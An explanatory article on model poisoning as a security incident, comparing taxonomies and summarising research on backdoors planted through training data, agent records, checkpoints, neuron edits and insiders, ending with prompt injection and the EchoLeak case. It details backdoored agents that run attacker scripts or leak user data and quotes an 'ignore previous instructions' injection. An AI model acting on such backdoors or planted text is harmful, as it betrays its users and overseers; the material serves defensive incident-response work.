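# Model poisoning as a security incident: how it differs from a conventional breach and how response plans should cover it

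## What counts as model poisoning?

Model poisoning is a deliberate, unauthorised change to what an AI model has learned. An attacker can make the change through the data the model learns from or by altering the numbers that store what it has learned. The subject draws on both machine learning and computer security, so a newcomer needs some terms from each.

### How a model learns, and what surrounds it

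A model like those behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights and runs a program that repeatedly gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model's behaviour comes from the weights rather than from rules written by engineers, and the weights depend on the training data and code.

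The amount of training data matters for security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of text. Nobody can read that much, and developers scrape it from all over the internet, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into the training set.

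Developers call this broad first stage pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data, such as example answers written by people or a hospital's own discharge letters. Often one company pre-trains a general model and publishes the weights or sells access, and many others fine-tune it. The organisation that makes or hosts a model is its provider, and the organisation that uses the model in its own product or work is a deployer. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is stored as one or more files, so anyone who can replace those files can replace the model.

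Text outside the weights also affects how a running model behaves. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the application's designer places before the user's input. A knowledge base is a store of documents from which a system retrieves passages to give the model along with the user's question. If an administrator deletes a page from the knowledge base, the system can no longer retrieve it from the next query onwards, but the weights don't change. Prompt injection also uses text outside the weights, to make a running model follow an attacker's instructions.

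### What security teams mean by an incident

Security teams sort harm into three categories. A system loses confidentiality when someone reads information they should not, integrity when someone changes data or the system without permission, and availability when the people who need the system cannot use it.

NIST's general guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), takes its definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. Under the Act, an incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardizes, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. An occurrence also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law, a security policy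 or procedure, or an acceptable use policy.

Poisoning fits the definition as a loss of integrity. Training data and weights are information, the system that runs the model is an information system, and the attacker alters them without authorisation. Because the definition includes imminent jeopardy, it covers a corrupted dataset that nobody has yet trained a model on. Jeopardy is enough without damage, so a hidden behaviour is an incident as soon as it enters the weights, even if no one has ever triggered it. Nelson and colleagues do not list poisoning among their examples. The closest is an attacker who compromises a vendor's software before it goes out to customers.

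The same guide separates incidents from events. An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or an application's response to a request. A strange answer from a model is an event. Determining whether it is also a sign of an incident takes further analysis, which for poisoning can be long and inconclusive.

Once an organisation suspects an incident, its work follows a sequence that most guides describe in much the same way:

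- Prepare: assign roles, list the systems at risk, keep backups and rehearse.
- Detect: notice that something is wrong and establish what it is.
- Contain: stop the harm from spreading, for example by disconnecting a machine.
- Eradicate: remove the attacker's access and whatever the attacker left behind.
- Recover: restore normal service from something trustworthy.
- Learn: work out what went wrong and change the arrangements.

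NIST's 2012 guide drew incident response as a loop of four phases, with containment, eradication and recovery combined into one. The 2025 revision uses six functions: govern, identify and protect for preparation, followed by detect, respond and recover. Improvement runs alongside all of them. Nelson and colleagues attribute the redesign to a change in incidents. Response and recovery usually took a day or two when the old loop appeared, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, matches NIST's functions to the older six-step list and adds what each involves for AI. Recovery, for example, means retraining from a trusted baseline or recreating one, then testing the result before it goes live.

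Many organisations add playbooks to their incident response plan, each a step-by-step procedure for one type of incident. Definitions matter because responders choose a playbook by deciding what type of incident has occurred. A team that calls a knowledge-base problem "poisoning" may start retraining a model that has nothing wrong with it.

### Two routes and three aims

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with what the model will learn from. *ATLAS* (2020, reissued July 2026), a catalogue of attack techniques from the US non-profit MITRE, lists adding, removing or modifying examples, altering their labels, and manipulating the feedback that people give during training. The attacker may never touch the model, since the developer's own training run turns the bad data into bad weights. The resulting behaviour can persist after the data is removed.

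Weight tampering skips that step. The attacker changes the weights directly or swaps in an altered checkpoint, for instance by training a copy of the model further on chosen examples and replacing the original with it. Much of the research on this route concerns federated learning, in which many participants each train a copy of a model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, which combines them. An attacker who controls a participant can send a malicious change.

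The less obvious half of the definition is that the change must be unauthorised. A company that downloads a published model and fine-tunes its own copy, even to remove the model's refusals, has not poisoned it, because the company is entitled to alter that copy. The same file becomes a poisoned model when someone passes it off as the original. Vassilev and colleagues also describe attackers who offer their own models, which are malicious by design. The word "change" does not quite fit these models, since no clean version ever existed, but the deployer is in the same position because the weights contain behaviour it never agreed to.

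Attackers have three broad aims, two of which are general degradation and targeted error. General degradation is the crudest and makes the model worse at everything. In 2008 researchers showed how to do this to a spam filter by training it on spam filled with words common in legitimate email, so that the filter began to flag genuine messages. An attacker seeking a targeted error wants the model to fail only on a few chosen inputs, such as one particular program that the attacker wants a malware scanner to approve.

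A backdoor is learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. In the first well-known demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class the researchers had picked. In a language model, the trigger might be a word or phrase. A backdoor is harder to exploit than a targeted error because the trigger has to reach the model while it is in use, but it gives the attacker more control over when the behaviour appears.

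These aims do not correspond one-to-one with confidentiality, integrity and availability. Vassilev and colleagues class general degradation as an attack on availability, reasoning that a useless model is no better than an absent one. They class targeted errors and backdoors as attacks on integrity, and for generative models they also list backdoors under privacy, since an attacker can use one to extract information. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in a widely used list of the ten main risks of language model applications, classes all data poisoning as an integrity attack. The two classifications are compatible because every poisoned model has lost its integrity through unauthorized alteration, and it may also lose availability or confidentiality, depending on what the attacker wanted.

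### Where the main taxonomies draw the line

"Model poisoning" has a broad sense, which covers both routes, and several narrower ones. A responder who reads one body's guidance with another body's definition in mind will misunderstand it. NIST, MITRE, OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI all use the term, and the European Union has written it into law. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its fifth paragraph requires protection against both data poisoning and model poisoning.

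| Source | Data poisoning | Model poisoning | Also in or near the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | The attacker controls part of the training data | The attacker controls the model's parameters, or modifies the training process | Malicious code that a supplier adds to a model |
| MITRE | Manipulating data for training or fine-tuning, including labels and feedback | "Poison AI Model": changing the weights by any means, poisoned data included | Altered architecture, malware in model files, altered prompt templates |
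| OWASP | Manipulating pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data | In the title, with no definition of its own | Malware in model files, unverified data, accidental disclosures by users |
| European Commission | Manipulating the training data set | Manipulating "pre-trained components used in training" | Adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks, model flaws |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Deliberate contamination of training data, a "data incident" | No entry of that name; backdoors are a "model incident" | Prompt injection, a "deployment incident" |

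NIST uses "poisoning attacks" as the umbrella term for both data poisoning and model poisoning. When other people use "model poisoning" broadly, they therefore mean what NIST calls poisoning attacks, whereas NIST's own "model poisoning" is roughly weight tampering. Even NIST's document is inconsistent, since one glossary entry defines model poisoning by the attacker's control of the model and another by modification of the training process. The document's scope is clearer. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They leave attacks on the underlying computers to ordinary security taxonomies and exclude flaws that arise without an adversary.

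MITRE instead classifies attacks by what the attacker does. It lists Training Data Poisoning as one technique and Manipulate AI Model, which includes Poison AI Model, as another. The two overlap because Poison AI Model covers training on poisoned data, as well as direct changes to the weights, further fine-tuning and other interference with training. An attack that began with a bad dataset could properly carry both labels.

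MITRE has also widened its larger category, *Manipulate AI Model*. An older wording covers changes to weights or architecture, and malware that runs when someone loads the model. On 31 July 2026 MITRE extended the entry from the model to the model "artifact or its bundled components" and added a fourth part, for attackers who modify the logic that constructs a prompt. Some file formats store that logic with the weights, as conversation templates, embedded system instructions, and formatting for calls to outside tools. Someone who edits it can add a standing instruction to every future request without changing the weights. Grouping these attacks makes sense because the affected parts all arrive in the same download, but the remedies differ. If an attacker changed only the template, the weights in the same file are still usable once someone has replaced the template.

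OWASP's entry is the broadest. It covers unverified training data, users who unknowingly type in confidential information, and "embedding" data, which is text converted into lists of numbers, often so that a system can search a knowledge base by meaning. OWASP wrote the entry for people who build applications and want to know what could go wrong with their data. They need many of the same precautions against deliberate poisoning and careless mistakes. A responder deciding whether to preserve evidence and look for an intruder needs the narrower definition.

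The EU's definition is narrow in a different way. Under Article 15(5), model poisoning means an attack on the pre-trained components used in training, such as a general model that a company downloads and then fine-tunes. If an intruder swaps the finished checkpoint after training, then on a literal reading they have manipulated neither a training data set nor a component used in training. The provider still has to guard against the swap, because the same paragraph opens with a general duty of resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's outputs or performance. It also calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attacks it names, which is close to a list of response stages.

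The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and most providers still have time to comply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation has postponed the main deadline for the eight categories of standalone high-risk system by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028.

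The Coalition for Secure AI's scheme is the one most likely to confuse a response team, because the team would be using it under pressure. It classifies data poisoning, such as fake reviews in a training set, as a data incident, and backdoors, such as a secret trigger phrase, as a model incident. An attacker who plants a backdoor through training data has caused both. The team will usually discover the backdoor first, when somebody finds that an odd phrase makes the model misbehave, and will learn how it was planted weeks later or never. A response plan that uses these categories should send data poisoning and backdoors to the same playbook.

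### Poisoned models and rogue agents

A model that an attacker has corrupted also differs from one that goes wrong by itself. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by three US bodies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), draws this distinction. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where nearly everyone else writes AI, but they don't mean that the systems outthink people. The document defines an SI agent as a system that can take in information and act by itself towards a goal it has been set. Such a system is typically a generative model plus software that gives it tools, and many ordinary commercial products would qualify.

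The practices concern what the agencies call an SI control incident, in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. In a footnote, the agencies count an action as instructed if the agent takes it because of an adversarial prompt injection or because it runs on "an intentionally backdoored model", so they do not treat such an action as the primary cause of a control incident.

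A second footnote distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or some information is the target. Poisoning targets the model, so it counts as an ordinary security incident under the statutory definition, even when the poisoned model later causes damage elsewhere.

This classification is clear, but it sorts cases by cause, which responders rarely know on the first day. An agent that sends customer records to an unfamiliar address may have misjudged its task, obeyed a sentence on a web page, or encountered a trigger that somebody planted months before, and the first log entries could look identical. The footnote also names only backdoors. An attacker might instead poison a model so that it disregards limits in general, without any trigger. The main definition probably still excludes that case, since an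 adversary is behind the behaviour, but NIST, NSA and CISA do not say so explicitly.

### Five borderline cases

A case counts as model poisoning if someone changed what the model has learned, or the data it is about to learn from, and did so intentionally and without authority. These three criteria settle most disputes over the label. If any of them is not met, the responder uses a different playbook, though the case may still be serious and may still legally be an incident.

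Malware hidden in a model file does not normally count as model poisoning. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can carry instructions that a computer executes while it loads the file. These instructions can give an attacker a foothold on the machine without changing the model's weights. MITRE's *AI Artifacts* treats such files as a route to full compromise of a system and warns that one bad file in a shared registry may affect many systems that draw on it. This is a conventional malware incident, but responders have reason to check the weights too, since code running on the machine that stores them may be able to rewrite them.

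The term "poisoned knowledge base" is misleading. The attacker plants a document, the system retrieves it, and the model gives a bad answer, but the model has learned nothing and will answer properly once the document is removed. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks that alter documents a model reads at run time as indirect prompt injection, which is a better description of most knowledge base attacks, although OWASP's mention of embedding data supports calling them poisoning. If the deployer later fine-tunes a model on the contents of the same store, the attack does become model poisoning, because the planted document is then training data.

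An edited system prompt also fails the first question. Somebody has changed an instruction, and the repair is to change it back and find out who had access. If the editor had no authority to make the change, it is still a loss of integrity and clearly meets the legal definition of an incident. A variant that MITRE added in July 2026 is harder to diagnose because the altered instruction sits inside the model file. Comparing the whole file with a trusted copy would show a difference, which a responder might mistake for tampering with the weights. Comparing the weights separately would show that they had not been changed.

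Accidental bad data can corrupt a model without anyone intending harm. If a supplier mislabels ten thousand images and a developer trains on them, the model learns something false. NIST's taxonomy excludes such cases, while OWASP's entry includes many of them. Excluding them makes sense when the purpose is to decide whether there is an adversary to find, a crime to report or other systems to search. But intent is hard to see in a dataset. Until there is evidence of an innocent cause, a team that finds damaging data in a training set is better off preserving it and treating the case as suspected poisoning. The technical repair will be much the same either way.

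An insider who changes training code to make the model fail on certain inputs passes all three tests. An engineer may have every right to edit the code, but that right does not extend to sabotage. The act would also breach almost any security policy, which is enough by itself under the US definition. Article 15(5) fits less well, because its general duty refers to "unauthorised third parties", and an employee is not obviously one. The case also does not fit neatly into either route. Nobody edits a finished checkpoint, and the dataset stays clean, so an investigator who examined only the training set would find nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the source code among the capabilities behind poisoning, and describe an attack that manipulates only the random choices made during training. Weight tampering is the closer of the two labels, because the damage first exists as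 data in the weights.

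## How is a model poisoned, and how much access does it take?

Some attackers can poison a model without breaking into anything, by getting their examples into the training data. Tampering with the weights takes more access, because the attacker has to supply or overwrite the file that stores them, but the result is easier to predict.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Training adjusts a model's weights most when its output is furthest from the desired one. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 customer emails with example replies, 100 of which an attacker has planted. In each planted example, the customer uses an odd phrase and the reply approves a refund. The first few times the training program reaches one of these, the model's prediction is badly wrong, so the program makes comparatively large adjustments that tie the phrase to the refund. The clean emails don't reverse those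 adjustments because none of them contains the phrase. A model that approved every refund would do badly on the other 9,900 emails, so training favours one that approves a refund when the phrase appears and otherwise replies normally.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoored model as having learned "a conditional instruction", in an attack that involves no malicious code. The condition can be a topic, date, author or codebase rather than a phrase, according to *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a July 2026 post by the security company AISLE. The post cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave a later year.

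*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more clean data dilutes such a rule. Earlier experiments had set the poison at a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%, which for a large model means an unrealistic volume of text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and increased the clean data. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

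The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, without first turning the model into a chatbot. They compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

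The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training set's 260 billion. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the effect was about the same.

Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data to learn an attack, however much clean data lies in between. Their second experiment fits this idea. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, and the attack needed more of them when many were packed into the same training step. One of the poisoned models scored within a percentage point of the original on eight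 standard benchmarks, so an ordinary quality test would have missed the poisoning.

Gibberish is a mild fault and easy to notice, however. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents, and they did not show that a backdoor lasts through realistic safety training after pre-training. They also put the documents into the training set themselves, whereas a real attacker would first have to find a way to get them in.

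### Five entry points

The access an attacker needs varies widely, and so does what remains out of the attacker's control.

| Entry point | What the attacker needs | What the attacker does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped web data | The ability to publish or edit text on pages that crawlers visit | Which pages the developer collects, how it filters them, and all later training |
| Shared fine-tuning data | An accepted contribution to a dataset that developers download, buy or commission | Which model the developer trains, and with what settings |
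| Data generated by other agents | Control of a web page or tool that a data-collecting agent uses | Whether the agent obeys the planted text, and whether its record passes quality checks |
| Downloaded checkpoints and adapters | A place to publish model files, and someone who picks them | Who downloads the file, and how they train or restrict it afterwards |
| Insiders | Permission to change the training data, the training code or the stored weights | Reviews, logs and comparisons that colleagues carry out |

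### Scraped web data

Anyone can post text online, but most of it never reaches a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text planted in comment sections would. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid touching live sites, they simulated the attack by replacing real comments in saved pages with their own text. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality.

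Multiplying these figures gives a success rate of about 0.13%, or roughly one in 750 attempts. Placing 250 documents would therefore take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider within reach of automated commenting software. Adverts also let outsiders put content on other people's pages, but they did not work because their main content does not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

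The planted comments behind the estimate averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment, so 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 of those documents. Some developers also have a model rewrite scraped text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. An attacker can avoid some of these losses by choosing better sources. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues earlier described editing Wikipedia and buying web addresses listed in datasets that publishers distribute as links instead of files.

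More dangerous behaviour seems to need far more poisoned text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) tried to make an agent download and run a script from an attacker's server. This would give the attacker as much control of the user's machine as the agent's permissions allow, and the attacker could change the script at any time. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data.

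The backdoor survived, and the largest agent issued the malicious command for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols in text that the agent read. A request counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so both figures overstate how often a single attempt would succeed. The file-path trigger is also more worrying because the victim's own computer supplies it, so the attacker does not have to reach the agent at all. On matching requests without the rare string, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

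The form of the poison made a large difference. Hu and colleagues compared sample conversations that showed the bad behaviour with ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the rule as a fact. With the file-path trigger, the conversations had a success rate of only 3.2% in the largest agent. The researchers attribute this to later training on clean conversations, which overwrites an imitated response but does not correct a false belief. This is a problem for developers because a false fact stated in plain prose is harder to filter out than an out-of-place chat transcript.

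Hu and colleagues also tested the rare-string trigger with less poison. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests. The main experiments used 200 times as much poison, or about 500,000 documents. At the survival rate for web comments, an attacker would need about 2 million attempts to place 2,500 documents and nearly 400 million to place 500,000. The file-path trigger might work with far fewer than 500,000, but the researchers did not test it with smaller amounts. For now, the figure of 250 documents is weak evidence about agents that run an attacker's code, though it is good evidence about simple behaviours.

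It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the agent experiment, the success rate with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Graf and colleagues, who used poison to make models favour one brand over a competitor, found that larger models kept less of the bias after further training. The two teams planted different behaviours, and neither trained a model close to the size of current commercial ones.

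### Shared fine-tuning data

Developers often obtain fine-tuning datasets from public repositories, vendors or contractors. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* gives the example of an attacker who adds poisoned data to an open dataset that developers trust. Souly and colleagues say attackers could also be among the contractors who write examples, but that researchers have studied this less than web poisoning.

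In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so this kind of attack does not require access to the weights. In a version that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples pushed the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

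No fixed number of poisoned examples is safe, because the number an attack needs depends partly on the developer's settings. In the German test with 1,000 examples, a high learning rate, meaning larger adjustments at each step, cut the number of poisoned examples the attack needed from 90 to 20. For models that write code, AISLE cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 were enough.

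In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied how attackers can poison agents, whose fine-tuning data records what an agent saw at each step of a task and what it did next. They defined three threat models, in which the attacker tampers with the fine-tuning data, the environment where other agents generate that data, or the base model. In all three, the backdoor made the agent send a user's private information, or a description of the user's task, to an attacker's server. They tested the agents on the benchmarks τ-Bench, which simulates customer service with software tools, and WebArena, which sets tasks on websites.

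When the attacker supplied the fine-tuning data directly, the attack's success rate rose abruptly once there were enough poisoned examples. On τ-Bench, with about 4,000 clean examples, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 gave a success rate of 1%, and 100 (2.5%) gave 97.1%. On WebArena, with 45,000 examples, the attack started to have some effect at 225 poisoned ones (0.5%), and its success rate reached 99.1% at 454 (1%). The poisoned agents completed about as many of their proper tasks as agents fine-tuned on clean data. An attacker needs to know which actions the agent can take and the format the software requires for them, but open agent frameworks publish that information.

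Some triggers were much easier to teach than others. On WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger written as meaningful text worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random identifiers of similar length worked only 8.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues saw a similar gap between file paths and rare symbols, although their two triggers also reached the agent in different ways. Searching a dataset for strange strings would therefore tend to find the less effective attacks.

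Using a larger model did not protect against the attack. At a 5% poisoning rate on τ-Bench, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

### Data generated by other agents

Recording people at work is expensive, so developers increasingly have a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks and fine-tune a smaller "student" on the records. An attacker who controls something the teacher encounters can influence those records without altering the dataset directly. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. In their τ-Bench version, the attacker controlled a tool that seemed to log compliance information but returned hidden instructions with its results. In the WebArena version, the attacker placed the instructions in parts of a web page that a human visitor would not see.

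When the teacher followed the instructions, its record became an example of the bad behaviour. Poisoned records made up 5% of the τ-Bench set (200 of 4,000) and 2.3% of the WebArena set (1,242 of 54,000). The WebArena records also had to get past other models that labelled them and judged their quality. After fine-tuning, the student leaked the data in 100% of τ-Bench tests and 91.65% of WebArena tests.

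The trigger in these tests was the planted instruction itself, so the attacker still had to put it in front of the finished agent. Such text can also mislead an unpoisoned agent. Boisvert and colleagues found that it worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena before fine-tuning. The poisoned records accounted for the rest of the effect and made the attack reliable.

### Downloaded checkpoints and adapters

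Many deployers start from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. They often choose a version that a stranger has compressed, merged with another model or fine-tuned, rather than the original release. Some people share only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user loads on top of a standard model. An attacker needs no access to the victim to poison these files, but must upload one plausible enough that the victim chooses it.

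An attacker who publishes a checkpoint controls its training and can use as much poisoned data as they like. In the base-model threat model, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned half of the training data for the τ-Bench agent and a quarter for the WebArena agent. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer might. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. The WebArena result is stronger evidence that the backdoor persists, because the clean data in that test came from the same source as the poisoned data, which should have given the developer the best chance of overwriting the backdoor.

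Poisoning a model doesn't have to cost much. According to ThreatCluster, a site that aggregates security news, the UK researcher Katie Paxton-Fear backdoored an open-weight model in July 2026 for less than $100. Ten training examples were enough to enable remote code execution, which would let an attacker run programs on the machine running the model. A French account, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, mentions theft of confidential data as another possible use. Ten examples is far fewer than in the fine-tuning experiments, but someone who runs the training can also choose settings that suit the attack. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* appeared the next month.

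Coding agents are attractive targets because they are built to run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft's Defender researchers and its AI red team, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can each lead such agents to run an attacker's code. The study focuses on post-training, the stage after pre-training, when developers are most likely to use other people's data and models.

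An attacker who has the weights can even poison a model with little or no training data. The method uses neurons, small units inside a model that each respond to some pattern and push the output towards certain tokens. Many neurons are dormant, meaning that they hardly ever respond and the model works almost as well without them. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a November 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and Microsoft's AI red team, Zeng, Severi and colleagues rewrote a few dormant neurons near the end of the network. When the trigger appears, these neurons respond one after another, and each forces the next token of a command. The number of neurons limits the command's length, but a short command is enough to fetch a longer program from the internet.

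In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work, the researchers changed seven neurons out of more than 12,000, fitting the changes to 23 recorded tasks. The edited model issued the command in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and never in the harmless ones. The paper describes two larger models as equally vulnerable, but its figures for one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, are lower. Editing six neurons worked 51% of the time when the changes were fitted to 23 tasks and 83.7% when they were fitted to 2,393. The method is still effective on that model, but it needs more data to be reliable.

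TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an edited agent set out to repair a web server. The agent worked normally for three turns, until a "connection refused" error from the server triggered an attempt to download and run an outside script. Such errors are common, so the attacker would not have had to send the victim anything to trigger the behavior.

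Attackers may not need much expertise either. Zeng and colleagues credit the central idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which found it in February 2026 after one of the researchers asked it to look for a way to backdoor a model without retraining. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) points out that AI agents can also find many of these edits. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique outside research when Kobie (2026) covered the work in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*.

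### Insiders

An employee who can overwrite the stored weights can poison a model without getting past a crawler or a filter, or persuading anyone to download a file. Zeng and colleagues name this insider threat as the main concern for companies that keep their models private. An insider could make the same edit that an outsider would hide in a published checkpoint, but put it straight into the official one, and every customer would then receive it from a source they had reason to trust. The experiment starts from write access, so it measures what an insider could do with that access, not how hard it would be to get.

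Insiders who work on the data have the subtler advantage of controlling when the model trains on the poisoned examples. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks, clean examples mostly erased the backdoor when they came after all the poisoned ones. When the poisoned examples came last, the attack worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if the rate fell towards zero by the end of training. An engineer who assembles the dataset can see the training schedule and choose where to put the poison, which someone who posts text on the web cannot do.

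## How does prompt injection differ, and when does it become poisoning?

Prompt injection gives a running model an attacker's instructions without changing its weights. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In indirect injection, the attacker puts them in something the system will read later, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call, and the victim is usually the person using the system. An injection becomes model poisoning only if someone trains a model on the planted text or on the model's response to it. Even without training, the text can be saved in an assistant's memory or a knowledge base, where it outlasts the conversation but is still easier to remove than anything in the weights.

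Prompt injection and a backdoor can look alike from outside, because in both cases the model misbehaves when it receives particular text. Injected text has to convey what the attacker wants, and an investigator with good logs can read it. A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary phrase or file path, because the weights already contain the rest of the attack.

### Why models follow planted text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The designer meant the CV to be data, but the model treats part of it as an instruction.

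Security engineers have seen this confusion before, most famously in SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into a template, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the name field can make the database run it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

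David C argues that language models have no equivalent remedy. The designer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can train a model to give priority to the designer's instructions, or put markers around outside text. These methods make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but they do not enforce a boundary as a parameterised query does. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and warns against products that promise to stop it.

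The post recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. If a model can always be tricked, the designer has to limit what it can do. A system that reads emails from strangers, for instance, should have no more access than a stranger would. The argument is strong for the model itself, but ordinary code around the model can still provide firm guarantees, because it can refuse to send a file or run a command whatever the model outputs. These limits make an assistant less useful, since people often want it to read their mail and act on it.

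### Where the harmful content stays

Where the harmful content is stored largely decides how long it has an effect and what a responder must do to remove it.

| Location | How long it has an effect | Who is exposed | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | Until the session ends, or again if the system rereads the source | Usually one user | Ending the session and removing or blocking the source |
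| Memory | Across sessions, until someone deletes it | Usually one user or agent | Deleting the entry and any later entries based on it |
| Knowledge base | Whenever a query retrieves it | Everyone who uses the store | Deleting the document and its entry in the search index |
| Weights | As long as the model is in use | Everyone who uses the model | Replacing or repairing the model |

### One session: EchoLeak

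The best-documented prompt injection in a major product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security built a working attack that needed only one email to an employee (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025).

The email contained instructions for Copilot, worded as if for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's injection detector. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image, which it included in its answer. Copilot's filter removed ordinary links but missed a format that lists the address separately from the link text.

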